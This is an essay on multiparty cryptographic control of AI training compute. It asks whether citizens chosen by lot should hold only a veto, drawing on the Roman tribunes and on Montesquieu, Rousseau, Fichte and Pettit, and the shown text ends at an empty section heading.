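# Roman tribunes and citizens chosen by lot: should lay holders of AI compute keys only be able to say no?

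## What it means to hold a key to AI compute

Multiparty control of AI compute is a proposal to let a very large computation, such as training a new AI model, run only if several independent parties authorise it. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A keyholder is a person or body whose consent or objection decides whether a given use of compute may proceed. The best-known proposals give that role to governments, regulators and auditors. A lay keyholder would be an ordinary citizen who is not an official, a developer or a technical expert.

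If citizens held keys to AI compute, someone would have to decide what those keys could do. One model is the Roman Republic's tribunes of the plebs, elected officers who protected the common citizens (plebeians) and could block the acts of magistrates and the Senate. The political theorist John McCormick has proposed a modern tribunate whose members would be chosen by lot. Neither office was designed for AI, so applying it to compute keys is an argument by analogy.

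### Training runs, and why anyone can control them

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which use huge sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those weights, and it often takes weeks or months. The developer feeds in vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet, and the network learns as an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights. A frontier run is a training run at least as large as any before it.

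Few companies can manage a frontier training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost at $10–100 million with the price of the hardware spread over its life, and at closer to $1 billion in total. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Those figures are two years old, and frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that pace, a run in late 2026 would be some sixteen times the size of one in late 2024. The rarity of these runs may matter more for a lay key. Belfield reckoned that the few companies able to do one would do so once or twice a year, and a panel of citizens could plausibly study a handful of runs a year, but not thousands.

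Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and very hard to take back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep other people away from them, and both chips and operations can be counted. The supply chain also makes control easier. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the goods on the nuclear export-control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

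All of this works better in principle than in practice. Ansari examined the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that regulators rely on the compute figures that developers report, with no independent technical way to check them. Regulators also cannot confirm that a developer has disclosed every run. Methods that spread training across distant sites are improving, and start-ups have already used them to train models of up to 10 billion weights. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the methods make training harder to detect.

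Compute is also only a proxy for what people care about. Belfield concedes that governments would do better to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but says they can't, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A keyholder at the start of a training run therefore judges a plan for a model that does not exist yet.

### The shared start switch

The version of the multiparty proposal discussed here comes from Sastry and colleagues, who would split control of the chips between several parties. Related ideas are older. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) traces one to 2018, a technique that splits a model's weights between several parties so that none of them holds the whole set.

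They start from a metaphorical "start switch", which the developer now holds alone. They would distribute control of it among several parties or hand it to a third party, and they imagine using digital "votes" and "vetoes" to allocate the power over large amounts of compute. These would cover the riskiest training runs and the riskiest uses of trained models (inference).

The key system uses multisignature cryptography. A digital signature is a string of numbers that only the owner of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that others can check without knowing the key. Under a multisignature rule, a file is authorised only once all the required parties have signed it.

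In rough outline, the developer would prepare the workload, meaning the code and instructions for the run. Each keyholder would receive some information about it and decide whether to sign. The manufacturer would have modified the chips' hardware and software so that they check the signatures and begin processing only if every keyholder has signed.

Sastry and colleagues think such controls are harder to defeat in hardware than in software, partly because hardware controls stay with a chip wherever it goes and whoever owns it. They cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires several authorised people to open it.

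Belfield describes the scheme as "akin to distributing a veto". That is right about the effect, though strictly speaking each party holds a power to approve, so a keyholder who is ill or can't make up her mind stops the run just as one who refuses does. The effect also depends on requiring every signature. Ansari describes a variant, from Petrie and colleagues, in which a chip's operating licence needs the approval of all, or only a majority, of a defined set of governments. If a citizens' panel were one of seven keyholders under a majority rule, the others could outvote it, so its key would not give it a veto.

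For a domestic scheme, Sastry and colleagues name government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible key holders, and they want the holders to have incentives to assess the risk of a run accurately. They don't list citizens, so a lay key is an extension of their scheme, and the arguments for it have to come from elsewhere.

They also acknowledge what could go wrong. Sharing the switch can be seen as diffusing power, because no lone actor can impose huge risks on everybody else, or as concentrating enormous power in each party that can veto a technical advance. They point out that well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable projects before. Keyholders also need to know enough about a run to judge it, but the details may be commercial secrets or sensitive in other ways. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a claim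 is true without revealing the data behind it. I expect this would solve at most half the problem for a lay keyholder.

 

Somebody would still have to explain to her what the proven claim means.

The authors call the idea speculative and say that only extreme scenarios may justify it. They also disagree among themselves about which of their paper's mechanisms would be desirable.

### How close it is to working

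Two years on, multiparty cryptographic control of training runs remains an idea. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI and rated this one "speculative", the lowest of four ratings. That rating, one below "requires R&D", is for concepts with no clear path to implementation. It may be a little harsh, because Ansari took the more conservative view wherever sources disagreed. But no prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do when one of them fails to respond, or how much delay the signing would add.

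The signature check looks like the easy part. One published design for a licence-checking circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, on a chip that has 80 billion. Making thousands of chips enforce the check against a determined owner is harder. Reuel and colleagues surveyed the field and found that the secure processing areas on AI chips mostly could not protect a computation spread over many chips, and that independent researchers had barely tested them. On-chip metering, which Ansari rates one step higher, is estimated to take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of the chips are in use. Multiparty control is unlikely to be quicker.

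A cruder version might not need new chips. Sastry and colleagues mention that software in a data centre could enforce rules of this sort, though it would be easier to alter than hardware. By extension, a law could forbid data-centre operators to start a large run until they had the required consents. That is an inference, and the law would work only if operators obeyed it, but it means we need not wait for the hardware to ask what a lay key should do.

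### Who can stop a run today

The developer can pause training at any time, and some developers did so in 2026. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can also cut it off by suspending its account or restricting its access to chips, both of which Ansari rates as currently deployable.

Governments have limited direct power over training. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and requires their developers to assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. The United States has no single comprehensive federal law governing AI development, according to lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models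 for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order's text in the Federal Register expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of either development or release. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary, although it includes internal controls during training and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

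The US government has used export controls to cut off access to finished AI models, though not to halt a training run. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department ended the restriction on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Whether the same authority could reach a training run is hard to say, partly because the government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute or any fixed rules to bind it. So regulators do face legal limits,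 but nobody outside government can say exactly where they lie.

Several proposals would draw clearer lines, and most of them concern models in use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but only of systems that an operator already offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The act would not cover a new model still in training. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

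Some proposals do cover training. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge in Washington suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, and would bar every other official from suspending its development or use. The threat would have to be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or severe injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In California, a state report recommends emergency shutdown orders and would have companies prepare procedures that include stopping training, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (roughly, "California moves to take the AI off-switch from companies"). All of these proposals give the power to an official or a judge, and none had become law by the start of December 2026.

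### Saying no, saying yes and saying nothing

Suppose a company wants to drill a deep well in a village, and the village draws twelve names from a hat to deal with the request. Choosing office-holders by lot in this way is called sortition. If the company may drill unless the twelve object, they have a blocking power, or veto: they can stop the drilling but cannot order it. If the company may not drill until the twelve expressly agree, they have an approval power. If it snows and the twelve never meet, the drilling goes ahead on schedule under a blocking power but never starts under an approval power. The rule for what happens when keyholders stay silent is called the default rule.

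Legislators already have to write such rules. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill that would require a government review before a developer deploys a powerful model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, so it would need the government's approval only until the deadline passed.

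The difference between approving and blocking also affects the engineering. A chip that waits for every signature gives each keyholder the power to approve, whatever that power is called. To let citizens only block, a designer would have to add a clock, so that the chips started after a set period unless a signed objection had arrived. This is an inference from the published design, and it raises the open question of how to treat signatories who do not respond. The clock would also create a new weakness, because someone who wanted the run to go ahead could benefit from intercepting an objection, whereas intercepting an approval would only delay the run.

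Should lay holders of compute keys, then, only be able to say no? There are four positions:

- Block only: citizens may stop a run, and may neither order one nor set its terms.
- Block, refer and impeach: citizens chosen by lot may also send a decision to a popular vote and bring charges against those in power.
- Approve and propose: a run needs the citizens' express consent, and they may put forward rules or projects of their own.
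- No lay veto: the power to stop a run stays with bodies other than a panel of citizens.

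## How the Roman tribunes could stop the state

The tribunes of the plebs commanded no soldiers, yet any one of them could halt public business in Rome. In *Quaestiones Romanae* (1936 translation), Plutarch reports the view that the tribunate was a check on magistracy rather than a magistracy itself. He compares it to a demurrer, a plea that ends a case without winning it.

A compute key that could only block would fit that description well, but the tribunes fit it less well because they also proposed laws and put people on trial. Their veto depended on thousands of people who had sworn to defend them.

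### An office won by walking out

By tradition, the office of tribune dates from 494 BC, early in the Republic. The patricians, a hereditary upper class, then controlled the consulship, which two chief magistrates held for a year at a time, and the Senate, which advised the consuls. Many of the other citizens, the plebeians, were in debt, and their creditors could imprison and beat them. When the consuls and the Senate gave them no relief, the plebeians left the city together and camped on a hill more than three miles away, which Romans later called the Sacred Mount. The plebeians produced most of Rome's food and filled much of its army, so the Senate reached an agreement with them.

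Livy gives those terms in his history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation). The plebeians would have their own magistrates, whom nobody was allowed to harm and who could protect citizens against the consuls. No patrician could hold the post. The plebeians elected two tribunes, who chose three colleagues, though Livy adds that some accounts mention only two tribunes in total. The modern historian Devereaux writes in *Collections* that there were ten by the 450s and that the number stayed there.

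Livy wrote more than four centuries after the event, and he admits that the names of two of the first five tribunes were in dispute. Koptev's *The Making of plebeian secessions in Roman historiography* questions the usual picture of these withdrawals, or secessions, as a revolutionary movement of the people. It is safest to treat the details of 494 as what later Romans believed. The evidence is much better for the third and second centuries BC, when the tribunate was already a settled part of the constitution.

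### What a tribune could do

Suppose a consul orders his attendants to seize a man in the Forum, Rome's main square. The man calls out to the tribunes, and one of them stands in the way. The attendants may not touch the tribune in any hostileway, so the arrest fails. Romans called this personal help *auxilium*. To make it available, the tribunes kept a sort of station in a public hall near the Forum, where they could watch the magistrates. Plutarch says a tribune's front door stood open day and night. Devereaux writes that by the late Republic, a magistrate would make a show of arresting an opponent, knowing that a friendly tribune would free him.

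*Auxilium* was a special case of *intercessio*, the tribunes' wider power of veto. A tribune could forbid a magistrate's act or a decree of the Senate, and could stop an assembly from voting if he stepped in before the voters had divided into their groups. Polybius is a good witness because he was a Greek who spent many years in Rome in the second century BC. In *Rome at the End of the Punic Wars*, he says a single tribune could suspend the Senate's deliberations or even keep it from meeting. The veto over the Senate may have grown out of physical obstruction. In an old story that Devereaux repeats with some caution, the first tribunes listened to debates from outside and blocked the exit if they disliked what they heard.

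Someone who can stop one thing can often get another in exchange. In the fifth century BC, Romans disputed whether going to war needed a vote of the people or only of the Senate. Livy says the tribunes forced the consul to put the war to a popular vote by threatening to stop the levy of troops.

The best-known case comes from the 370s BC. Two tribunes, Licinius and Sextius, proposed reforms that would open the consulship to plebeians, but some of their fellow tribunes, protected by a bodyguard of patricians, vetoed the bills. According to Livy, Sextius then announced that he would veto the election of magistrates. By tradition, he and Licinius blocked elections for years, until the patricians conceded in 367. This suggests, though only by inference, that citizens with a blocking key could bargain in the same way, by holding up a training run until the developer agreed to something else. A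 rule allowing citizens only to say no might therefore not be enough, by itself, to keep them from setting terms.

Tribunes could also initiate action. They could convene the plebeian assembly and propose bills to it, and from 287 BC its laws bound all Romans, including patricians. By custom they asked for the Senate's approval first, though no law required it. They prosecuted treason, a charge that Romans sometimes stretched to cover extreme incompetence in office, and they seem to have levied fines. The nineteenth-century historian Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, describes a stronger version of this power, in which a tribune could call even a serving consul to account, order his arrest, and sentence him to a fine or to death.

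So the tribunate was never purely negative, but Devereaux calls it a "blocking magistracy" and says that most of what tribunes did was stop things from happening. The famous tribunes, such as the reforming brothers Tiberius and Gaius Gracchus, are known for their laws, while the sources tend not to name tribunes who only cast a veto. Devereaux's claim is a judgement, since unrecorded vetoes can't be counted, but it fits what Plutarch and other ancient writers thought the office was for.

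### One veto, from threat to withdrawal

In 187 BC the general Marcus Fulvius came back from a war in Greece and asked the Senate for a triumph, the victory procession that was a commander's great reward. According to Livy's *The History of Rome, Book XXXIX*, the tribune Marcus Abutius said he would veto any decision made before the consul Marcus Aemilius returned to Rome. Aemilius, who was Fulvius's enemy, had asked Abutius to keep the question open for him. Abutius pointed out that Fulvius would lose only time.

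Fulvius objected that he and his army, with all their booty and prisoners, should not have to wait outside the gates for Aemilius, who he said was in no hurry to come home. He also complained that Aemilius had used a thinly attended Senate to pass a decree that Fulvius had not taken the town of Ambracia by force. Fulvius said the fighting around its walls had lasted fifteen days and killed more than three thousand of the enemy.

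The senators sided with Fulvius. Some begged Abutius to give way and others scolded him, but in Livy's account nobody claimed a right to overrule him. A speech by a fellow tribune, Tiberius Gracchus, the father of the two reformers, moved him most. Gracchus said it was bad enough for an official to pursue his own quarrels, and disgraceful for a tribune to pursue somebody else's. He said the Roman people had given Abutius his office to protect private citizens, and Abutius was using it to enlarge a consul's power. Abutius left the meeting. A praetor, a magistrate ranking just below the consuls, then put the motion, and the Senate voted the triumph.

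Fulvius had meant to hold the procession in January, but he brought it forward to December. Abutius had written to Aemilius about dropping the veto, and Aemilius had set out for Rome to stop the procession himself, delayed only by illness on the road.

Abutius never cast his veto. The threat alone held up the vote, and he was asking only for a delay. Livy's account matches Devereaux's description of the procedure, in which tribunes took part in the Senate's meetings and could veto the outcome of any debate. The speeches are less reliable, because ancient historians usually composed them. They are better evidence of what Romans thought a tribune was for than of what Gracchus said that day.

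The episode also fits poorly with Polybius's view that the tribunes' special task was to voice whatever most pleased the people, since Abutius was doing a favour for a consul.

### Where the power ran out

A tribune had great power over whatever was in front of him and much less over anything else. In *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation), Gellius describes a case from the time of Augustus in which a woman appealed to the tribunes against a jurist called Labeo. They sent a messenger, probably to his country house, to summon him to answer her. Labeo replied that tribunes had the right to arrest people but not to summon them, so they could come and arrest him. Gellius thinks this was overconfident, since the tribunes could also imprison anyone they could arrest. But he explains that the rule came from the office's purpose, which was to stop injustice happening before the tribunes' eyes. Tribunes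 therefore had to be present, and the law did not let them leave the city at night.

If no tribune turned up, the magistrate's act went ahead. In the terms used for compute keys, the tribunes had a blocking power, and silence counted as permission.

The tribunes' powers also ended at the *pomerium*, the formal boundary of the city. Nearly all political business happened inside it, so the limit made little difference in civilian matters. But a general in the field could ignore the tribunes, so they had to act before he left. Cicero, in *On the Agrarian Law*, says that tribunes often held up the law that gave a consul his military authority. He objected only to careless use of that power. Similarly, a compute key that worked only at the start of a training run could not stop it later, and a national key could not stop a run in another country. Both comparisons are inferences.

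A tribune served for one year, and by the second century BC it was no longer acceptable to serve two terms in a row. He also had nine colleagues, any of whom could block him. One tribune, Gaius Atinius Labeo, ordered the censor Quintus Metellus to be thrown from the Rock, a cliff used for executions, because Metellus had left him off the list of senators. The other tribunes helped Metellus prevent it, according to Livy's *Periochae 56-60*. Tribunes also opposed each other over legislation. When two of them proposed to repeal an earlier tribune's wartime law limiting women's gold and coloured clothing, two others vowed never to allow the repeal, according to Livy's *The History of Rome, Book XXXIV*.

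Any one tribune could block the rest. This favoured inaction, and in Livy's account the Senate's leaders took advantage of it by finding friendly tribunes and asking them to veto the others. Anyone designing a citizens' panel would have to decide whether to copy this rule. The Roman case suggests that a panel on which any single member could stop a training run would probably stop more runs than one that decided by majority, and that a developer who wanted a rival's run stopped would need to win over only one member.

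### Who held the office

The plebeian assembly elected the tribunes every year rather than drawing them by lot, and the outgoing tribunes ran the election. Many tribunes were not ordinary people. "Plebeian" was a legal status that families held regardless of income, and by the middle Republic some plebeian families were rich and powerful. Devereaux thinks the earliest tribunes came from outside the governing elite, but that the post later became a regular step in the careers of eminent plebeians. The father of the Gracchi, for example, went on to be consul twice. Less prominent men still won election, and many of them rose no higher.

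Plutarch describes the tribune as a humbler figure, who dressed and lived like everybody else and, in a saying he quotes, had to let people tread on him. Some tribunes may have lived like that, but his account reads more like an ideal than a description of men who expected to become consuls.

A young aristocratic tribune who wanted higher office had good reason not to annoy the Senate with a veto, and one of lower standing was much weaker than the ex-consuls he might offend. Devereaux argues that tribunes therefore tended to act together and with the open backing of a crowd, and that they often conferred before deciding on the most sensitive questions. This restraint rested on custom, and it broke down from 133 BC onwards.

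Citizens chosen by lot would not run for re-election. That would seem to give the people they were checking less hold over them, but also to give the citizens one less reason to use the veto sparingly.

### Why anyone obeyed

An oath, rather than any physical barrier, deterred a consul's attendants from dragging a tribune out of the way. The plebeians had sworn to defend their tribunes, with violence if necessary, and a person who harmed one became *sacer*, forfeit to the gods, so that anybody could kill him without punishment. Historians call the tribunes sacrosanct because of this protection. It began as an arrangement among the plebeians, but by the third century BC the whole Roman state accepted it as law.

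But people can forget an oath. The Romans suspended the tribunate in the middle of the fifth century while a board of ten men drew up a code of laws. When the office returned in 449, Livy says, people had almost forgotten that the tribunes were inviolable. The Romans revived the old rites and added a statute under which an attacker's life was forfeit to Jupiter and his property was sold to benefit a temple.

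That statute also covered the aediles, the tribunes' assistants, but Roman jurists held that it only made the attacker accursed and did not make anyone sacrosanct. Livy explains that the tribunes were sacrosanct because of the plebeians' ancient oath. Their strongest protection therefore came from a promise that ordinary people had made to one another, which the government the tribunes were checking could not simply repeal.

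The threat of another mass withdrawal backed up the oath. The plebeians carried it out in 449, after the board of ten had stayed past its term and abused its powers, and they refused to return until they had tribunes again. Writers disagree on how many secessions there were, but one modern count has five between 494 and 287 BC. Each time, the Senate could not feed or defend Rome for long without the people who had left.

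Even so, the protection sometimes failed. According to tradition, the tribune Genucius died at home in 473 BC, on the morning he was due to prosecute the previous year's consuls. Most accounts treat the death as murder, though one ancient writer said there was no sign of violence. His frightened colleagues then failed to block a levy of troops.

Public opinion could also turn against a veto. Livy tells of a consul in the early third century BC who celebrated a triumph although seven of the ten tribunes had vetoed it and the whole Senate opposed him. The other three tribunes supported him, and the crowd was delighted. The seven had a formal right to stop him, but evidently nobody was willing to enforce their veto.

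A legislator could try to write a bill to get around the veto. Cicero attacked a land bill, written by a tribune, under which an official would receive his powers even if a tribune vetoed the law conferring them.

### What could stand behind a compute key

The proposals for shared control of compute do not rely on anything like the plebeians' oath, so any comparison is an inference. The hardware could partly replace the oath. If a chip will not start a run without a citizen's signature, the citizen does not need a crowd to enforce her refusal. She would still need protection from threats, bribes and dismissal. Criminal law could provide much of that protection, but it would protect her least from the government, which enforces the law.

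But a lock works only on the chips that have it. A developer might find other chips, and a legislature could abolish the panel or declare that a run may proceed despite its objection, much as the bill that Cicero attacked would have done. The citizens would then need an equivalent of the walk to the Sacred Mount, and it is hard to see what that would be. The plebeians could withhold food and military service, but the general public does not operate data centres, so it could not stop a run by refusing to work. Customers could cancel their subscriptions and voters could punish the politicians responsible, but a training run might well finish before either had much effect.

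Engineers, data-centre staff and power suppliers could act faster. If enough of them pledged in advance to stop work whenever someone overrode the panel, the pledge would be the closest equivalent to the plebeians' oath. It would also make the citizens' veto depend on a small group of skilled workers, who might defend some of the panel's decisions and not others.

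## The case for a power only to block

Roman tribunes could do more than veto. A tribune with only a veto would have been weaker, but he might also have been less dangerous. The argument is that ordinary people can recognise a danger without knowing how to run a state, and that a body that can only say no is hardly worth corrupting and cannot take over the government. If that is right, it is a reason to give lay keyholders only a power to block.

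The argument draws on Montesquieu, Rousseau, Fichte and Pettit. None of them made the whole argument, and Montesquieu would not have given ordinary citizens the veto. None was writing about compute, so every application to it here is an inference.

### Rejecting without resolving

Montesquieu, in *Of the Constitution of England*, a chapter of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), distinguishes a power of resolving from a power of rejecting. Resolving means making a rule on one's own authority or amending somebody else's. Rejecting means annulling a decision that somebody else has taken, and his example is the Roman tribunes. Suppose the lower house of a parliament votes for a tax of ten per cent. An upper house that could resolve might raise it to twelve or write a different tax, while one that could only reject would have to accept the ten per cent tax or block it. The French term for the power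 of rejecting is *faculté d'empêcher*, the faculty of preventing. *La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher* (2004) points out that the concept is commonplace among French constitutional lawyers, though they do not all give it the same features.

Montesquieu wanted hereditary nobles to form one part of the legislature, but feared they would look after themselves and forget the people. He would therefore let them only reject laws, not write or amend them, where somebody stood to gain a lot by corrupting them, as with laws that raised money for the government. This would stop them from adding an exemption to a tax bill. He also wanted the monarch to be able to reject laws, since otherwise the legislature would soon strip him of his powers.

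Montesquieu gives the veto to nobles and a king. He calls the people "absolutely incapable" of making decisions that have to be carried out, and says they should only elect representatives. Anyone who wants citizens to hold a veto can use his argument against letting them make active decisions, but must also argue that they would be good at refusing.

Rousseau comes closer to a citizens' veto in *The Tribunate*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762; English edition from Standard Ebooks). His tribunate keeps the balance between the government and the people but takes no part in making laws or carrying them out. He thinks this makes it stronger: "while it can do nothing, it can prevent anything from being done." People revere it, as the defender of the laws, more than they revere the prince who executes them. The chapter implies, without stating it, a reason why such a sweeping power should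 be safe. In his account the tribunate becomes a tyranny by taking over powers it was only supposed to restrain, so one that kept to preventing would stay harmless. Even then he wants it "wisely tempered", because a tribunate only slightly too strong upsets the whole state.

The contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit has a milder version. He holds that a person is free when nobody has unchecked power over her. Citizens already write the law indirectly through elections, and he would let them edit it as well. A newspaper editor can send back an article she did not write, and citizens can similarly challenge decisions in court, complain to an ombudsman or protest. A lecture handout from Colorado State University (2025) similarly distinguishes "selectional" control, by which citizens choose who governs, from "contestatory" control, by which they challenge what the government does. According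 to the handout, contestatory control requires freedom of information, exchange and association. A lay keyholder who could not see the plans for a training run would lack the necessary information.

Pettit's editors are much weaker than tribunes. An editor can get a challenge heard, but someone else normally decides it. Pettit's critics fault him for this limit.

### Suspending the whole government

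In *The Science of Rights* (first published in German in 1796–97), the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte went furthest in working out how a body that can only block would operate. In his state, nobody can appeal against the government's decisions, and only the people may judge the government. But the people must assemble before they can act as a body. A private person who summons them is a rebel, and a guilty government will not summon them to judge it. So Fichte has the constitution name officers in advance who can summon the people. He calls them ephors, after the magistrates who watched over the kings of Sparta.

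Fichte's ephors supervise the government constantly, but they may not overturn a judgment or stop a particular order. If they could, they would be judges and the government would no longer be supreme. They can only suspend the entire government at once. Fichte calls this a state interdict, by analogy with the church's power to withhold its services.

Once the ephors announce the interdict, officials become private persons and their orders are void. Fichte thinks the ephors need no force for this, because whoever loses a ruling by these officials will ignore it, and whoever wins can't rely on it. The announcement also summons the people, who gather in large crowds at various places, ready to put down any resistance. The ephors bring charges and the government answers. The people then decide whether the government acted justly, and the losing side is guilty of high treason.

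That includes ephors who honestly believed the state was in danger. Fichte replies that a government can err honestly too, and that in such matters an error is as dangerous as a bad intention. The people elect the ephors for a fixed term, and nobody may apply for the post. The ephors are well paid, and even threatening one is treason. When they leave office, they must account for what happened during their term. If an injustice is still going on, their successors must suspend the government and put the old ephors on trial along with it.

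Fichte wants "old and experienced men" rather than laypeople to hold this power, and ordinary citizens take part only when they give their verdict. Städtler (2017) interprets the arrangement as a way for political power to limit itself by constitution while remaining sovereign.

By 1812 Fichte had decided that the ephorate would not work. He asked who would stop the ephors from starting a revolution against a government that had broken no law. He also asked whether a government that held all the force would get rid of them at the outset, as the Roman patricians had killed tribunes. The people's verdict would be legally final but might still be wrong, and he now wondered whether a few of the wisest deserved more trust than a majority. He still thought the principle was correct and blamed mankind for being too bad to live by it. These second thoughts come from lecture notes. In his introduction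 to Fichte's *Rechtslehre*, Richard Schottky describes the notes as fragmentary and in places little more than keywords, so it would be unwise to rely on their exact wording.

Arrese Igor argues in *Morality and State in the Fichtean Political Philosophy* that the early version was already flawed because it assumes virtuous ephors, although Fichte wanted a theory of law that did not depend on anybody's morals. Fichte presumably meant the threat of a treason trial to restrain ephors who lacked virtue. But normally only the ephors can call the trial, so corrupt ephors need fear only their successors or a general uprising.

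Fichte kept part of the idea. Wherever people can think and speak freely, he wrote, public opinion already does the ephors' job by warning the government and, if that fails, calling the people together. He had the French Revolution in mind, and he thought it had ended badly for the people. He was left with free speech and a hope of moral progress, which is closer to Pettit's contestation than to a veto.

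### What a blocker needs to know

Put together, these writers supply most of an argument for letting citizens block and do nothing else:

- Recognising a threat takes less knowledge than designing a policy, so ordinary citizens can do it.
- A power only to block offers little to anyone who steals or buys it.
- A body that can only block cannot itself seize power.

The claim about knowledge fits common sense. A diner can tell that the soup is off without being able to cook. Montesquieu makes a similar point about elections when he says that few people can measure a candidate's ability exactly, but anyone can tell roughly whether he is better qualified than most of his neighbours. Fichte thinks that citizens with "ordinary power of judgment" could easily decide the ephors' case, because they need only answer yes or no.

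But Fichte also assumes that the facts will be plain to everybody by then, because the ephors have investigated and the government has already done what it is accused of. A keyholder has only a plan to judge, and a plan can look safe and still be dangerous. She could probably see that a developer had skipped a safety test it had promised to carry out, or that the security audit in front of her was two years old, so the assumption holds up well for broken promises. It holds up badly for forecasts, such as whether a new training method will produce a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon, because she would need expert help and the experts might disagree.

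To decide whether a danger justifies a veto, a key holder would also have to consider what the world loses if she stops a harmless run.

Another problem, which defenders of a block-only key tend to miss, is that a citizen needs to know the same things to decide whether to object to a run as to decide whether to consent to it. Montesquieu more or less grants this when he says that someone with the power to reject may also approve, but that his approval only declares that he does not intend to reject. Blocking does take less knowledge than designing, so the argument from competence is a good reason not to have citizens draft the rules for AI, but it is no reason to prefer their veto to their consent.

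### What a stolen veto is worth

A power to approve and a power only to block differ in what a thief can do with stolen keys. Suppose a run needs signed consent from a regulator, an auditor and a citizens' panel. An intruder who has access to the chips and copies all three signing keys can start a run that none of the three agreed to. Now suppose the three can only sign objections, and a run starts unless one of them objects in time. An intruder who copies those keys can stop other people's runs, but the keys do not help him start his own, and the real keyholders can still object to it.

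The damage from a forged objection is also easier to repair than the damage from forged consent. A forged objection delays a training run until the panel disowns it, but a run started on forged consent may have produced a finished model before anyone notices, and a thief can copy the model's weights and take them elsewhere.

A key that can only block a run is safer against forgery, but this advantage is limited because its holders are more exposed to being silenced. Somebody who wants the run to go ahead doesn't need to steal a veto. He could intercept an objection, or frighten or pay the citizens into staying silent.

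A veto is also valuable to anyone who wants something stopped. Montesquieu's nobles could block a tax, though they could not exempt themselves from it, and a rich man who expected to pay it would have good reason to help them. Similarly, a developer with the best model on the market would gain if a citizens' panel kept blocking its rivals.

So a power only to block is much more useful to people who want to keep things as they are than to people who want to do something. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether it seems worse to allow a harmful run or to block a useful one. If the greater danger is a run that should never have started, a corrupt key holder who can only stop runs is better than one who can start them. People who expect the next model to help cure diseases will find this less reassuring, because a corrupt holder could block that model.

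### Whether a blocker can take over

Rousseau accepted that a body with only the power to block can become tyrannical, since all three of his examples did. Sparta's ephors killed King Agis, and Rousseau thought the crime and its punishment together hastened the end of the republic. Venice's Council of Ten had become "a tribunal of blood" that patricians and people both dreaded. Rome's tribunes gradually gained excessive power, which eventually protected the emperors who destroyed the republic. Augustus, the first emperor, took the tribunes' powers, including their inviolability, without holding the office.

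In each case, according to Rousseau, the body had begun to do more than block. His account preserves the premise that a body able only to block cannot seize power. But it also makes the premise less useful, because limiting a body to blocking in a constitution does not guarantee that it will stay within that limit.

Rousseau's remedy was to suspend the tribunate for periods fixed by law. These would be too short for abuses to take hold, and special commissions could shorten them further in an emergency. Each new tribunate would start with the powers the law gave it, rather than those its predecessors had picked up. He said no government had tried this. He also remarked that a tribunate grows weaker as it grows larger, which he thought was why the Senate had let the Roman tribunes double their number.

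Lay keyholders could come close to his temporary tribunate. Frontier training runs are rare, so officials could summon a fresh panel for each one and dissolve it afterwards, and no panel would last long enough to accumulate much power. The case for a block-only key is also stronger than the case for the Roman office on this point, because a tribune's limits were partly a matter of custom and a determined man could stretch them, whereas a key that produces only signed objections cannot be used to give an order.

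Montesquieu and Fichte would still dislike a veto over each training run, for a different reason. Montesquieu thought the tribunes' power "faulty" because it stopped the executive as well as legislation. He said that executive acts are mostly brief and need speed, and that holding them up had caused endless harm. Fichte would not let his ephors stop any single decision. A company's decision to begin a run looks more like an executive act than a law, so both would presumably prefer a veto over the general rules for training. Montesquieu's worry about speed has less force here, since developers prepare for frontier runs well beforehand, and a panel that started work alongside the developer's engineers might add little delay. Fichte's worry is harder to dismiss, because citizens who stop one run and allow the next are acting as judges, and people will ask what law they are applying.

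### Bargaining with a veto

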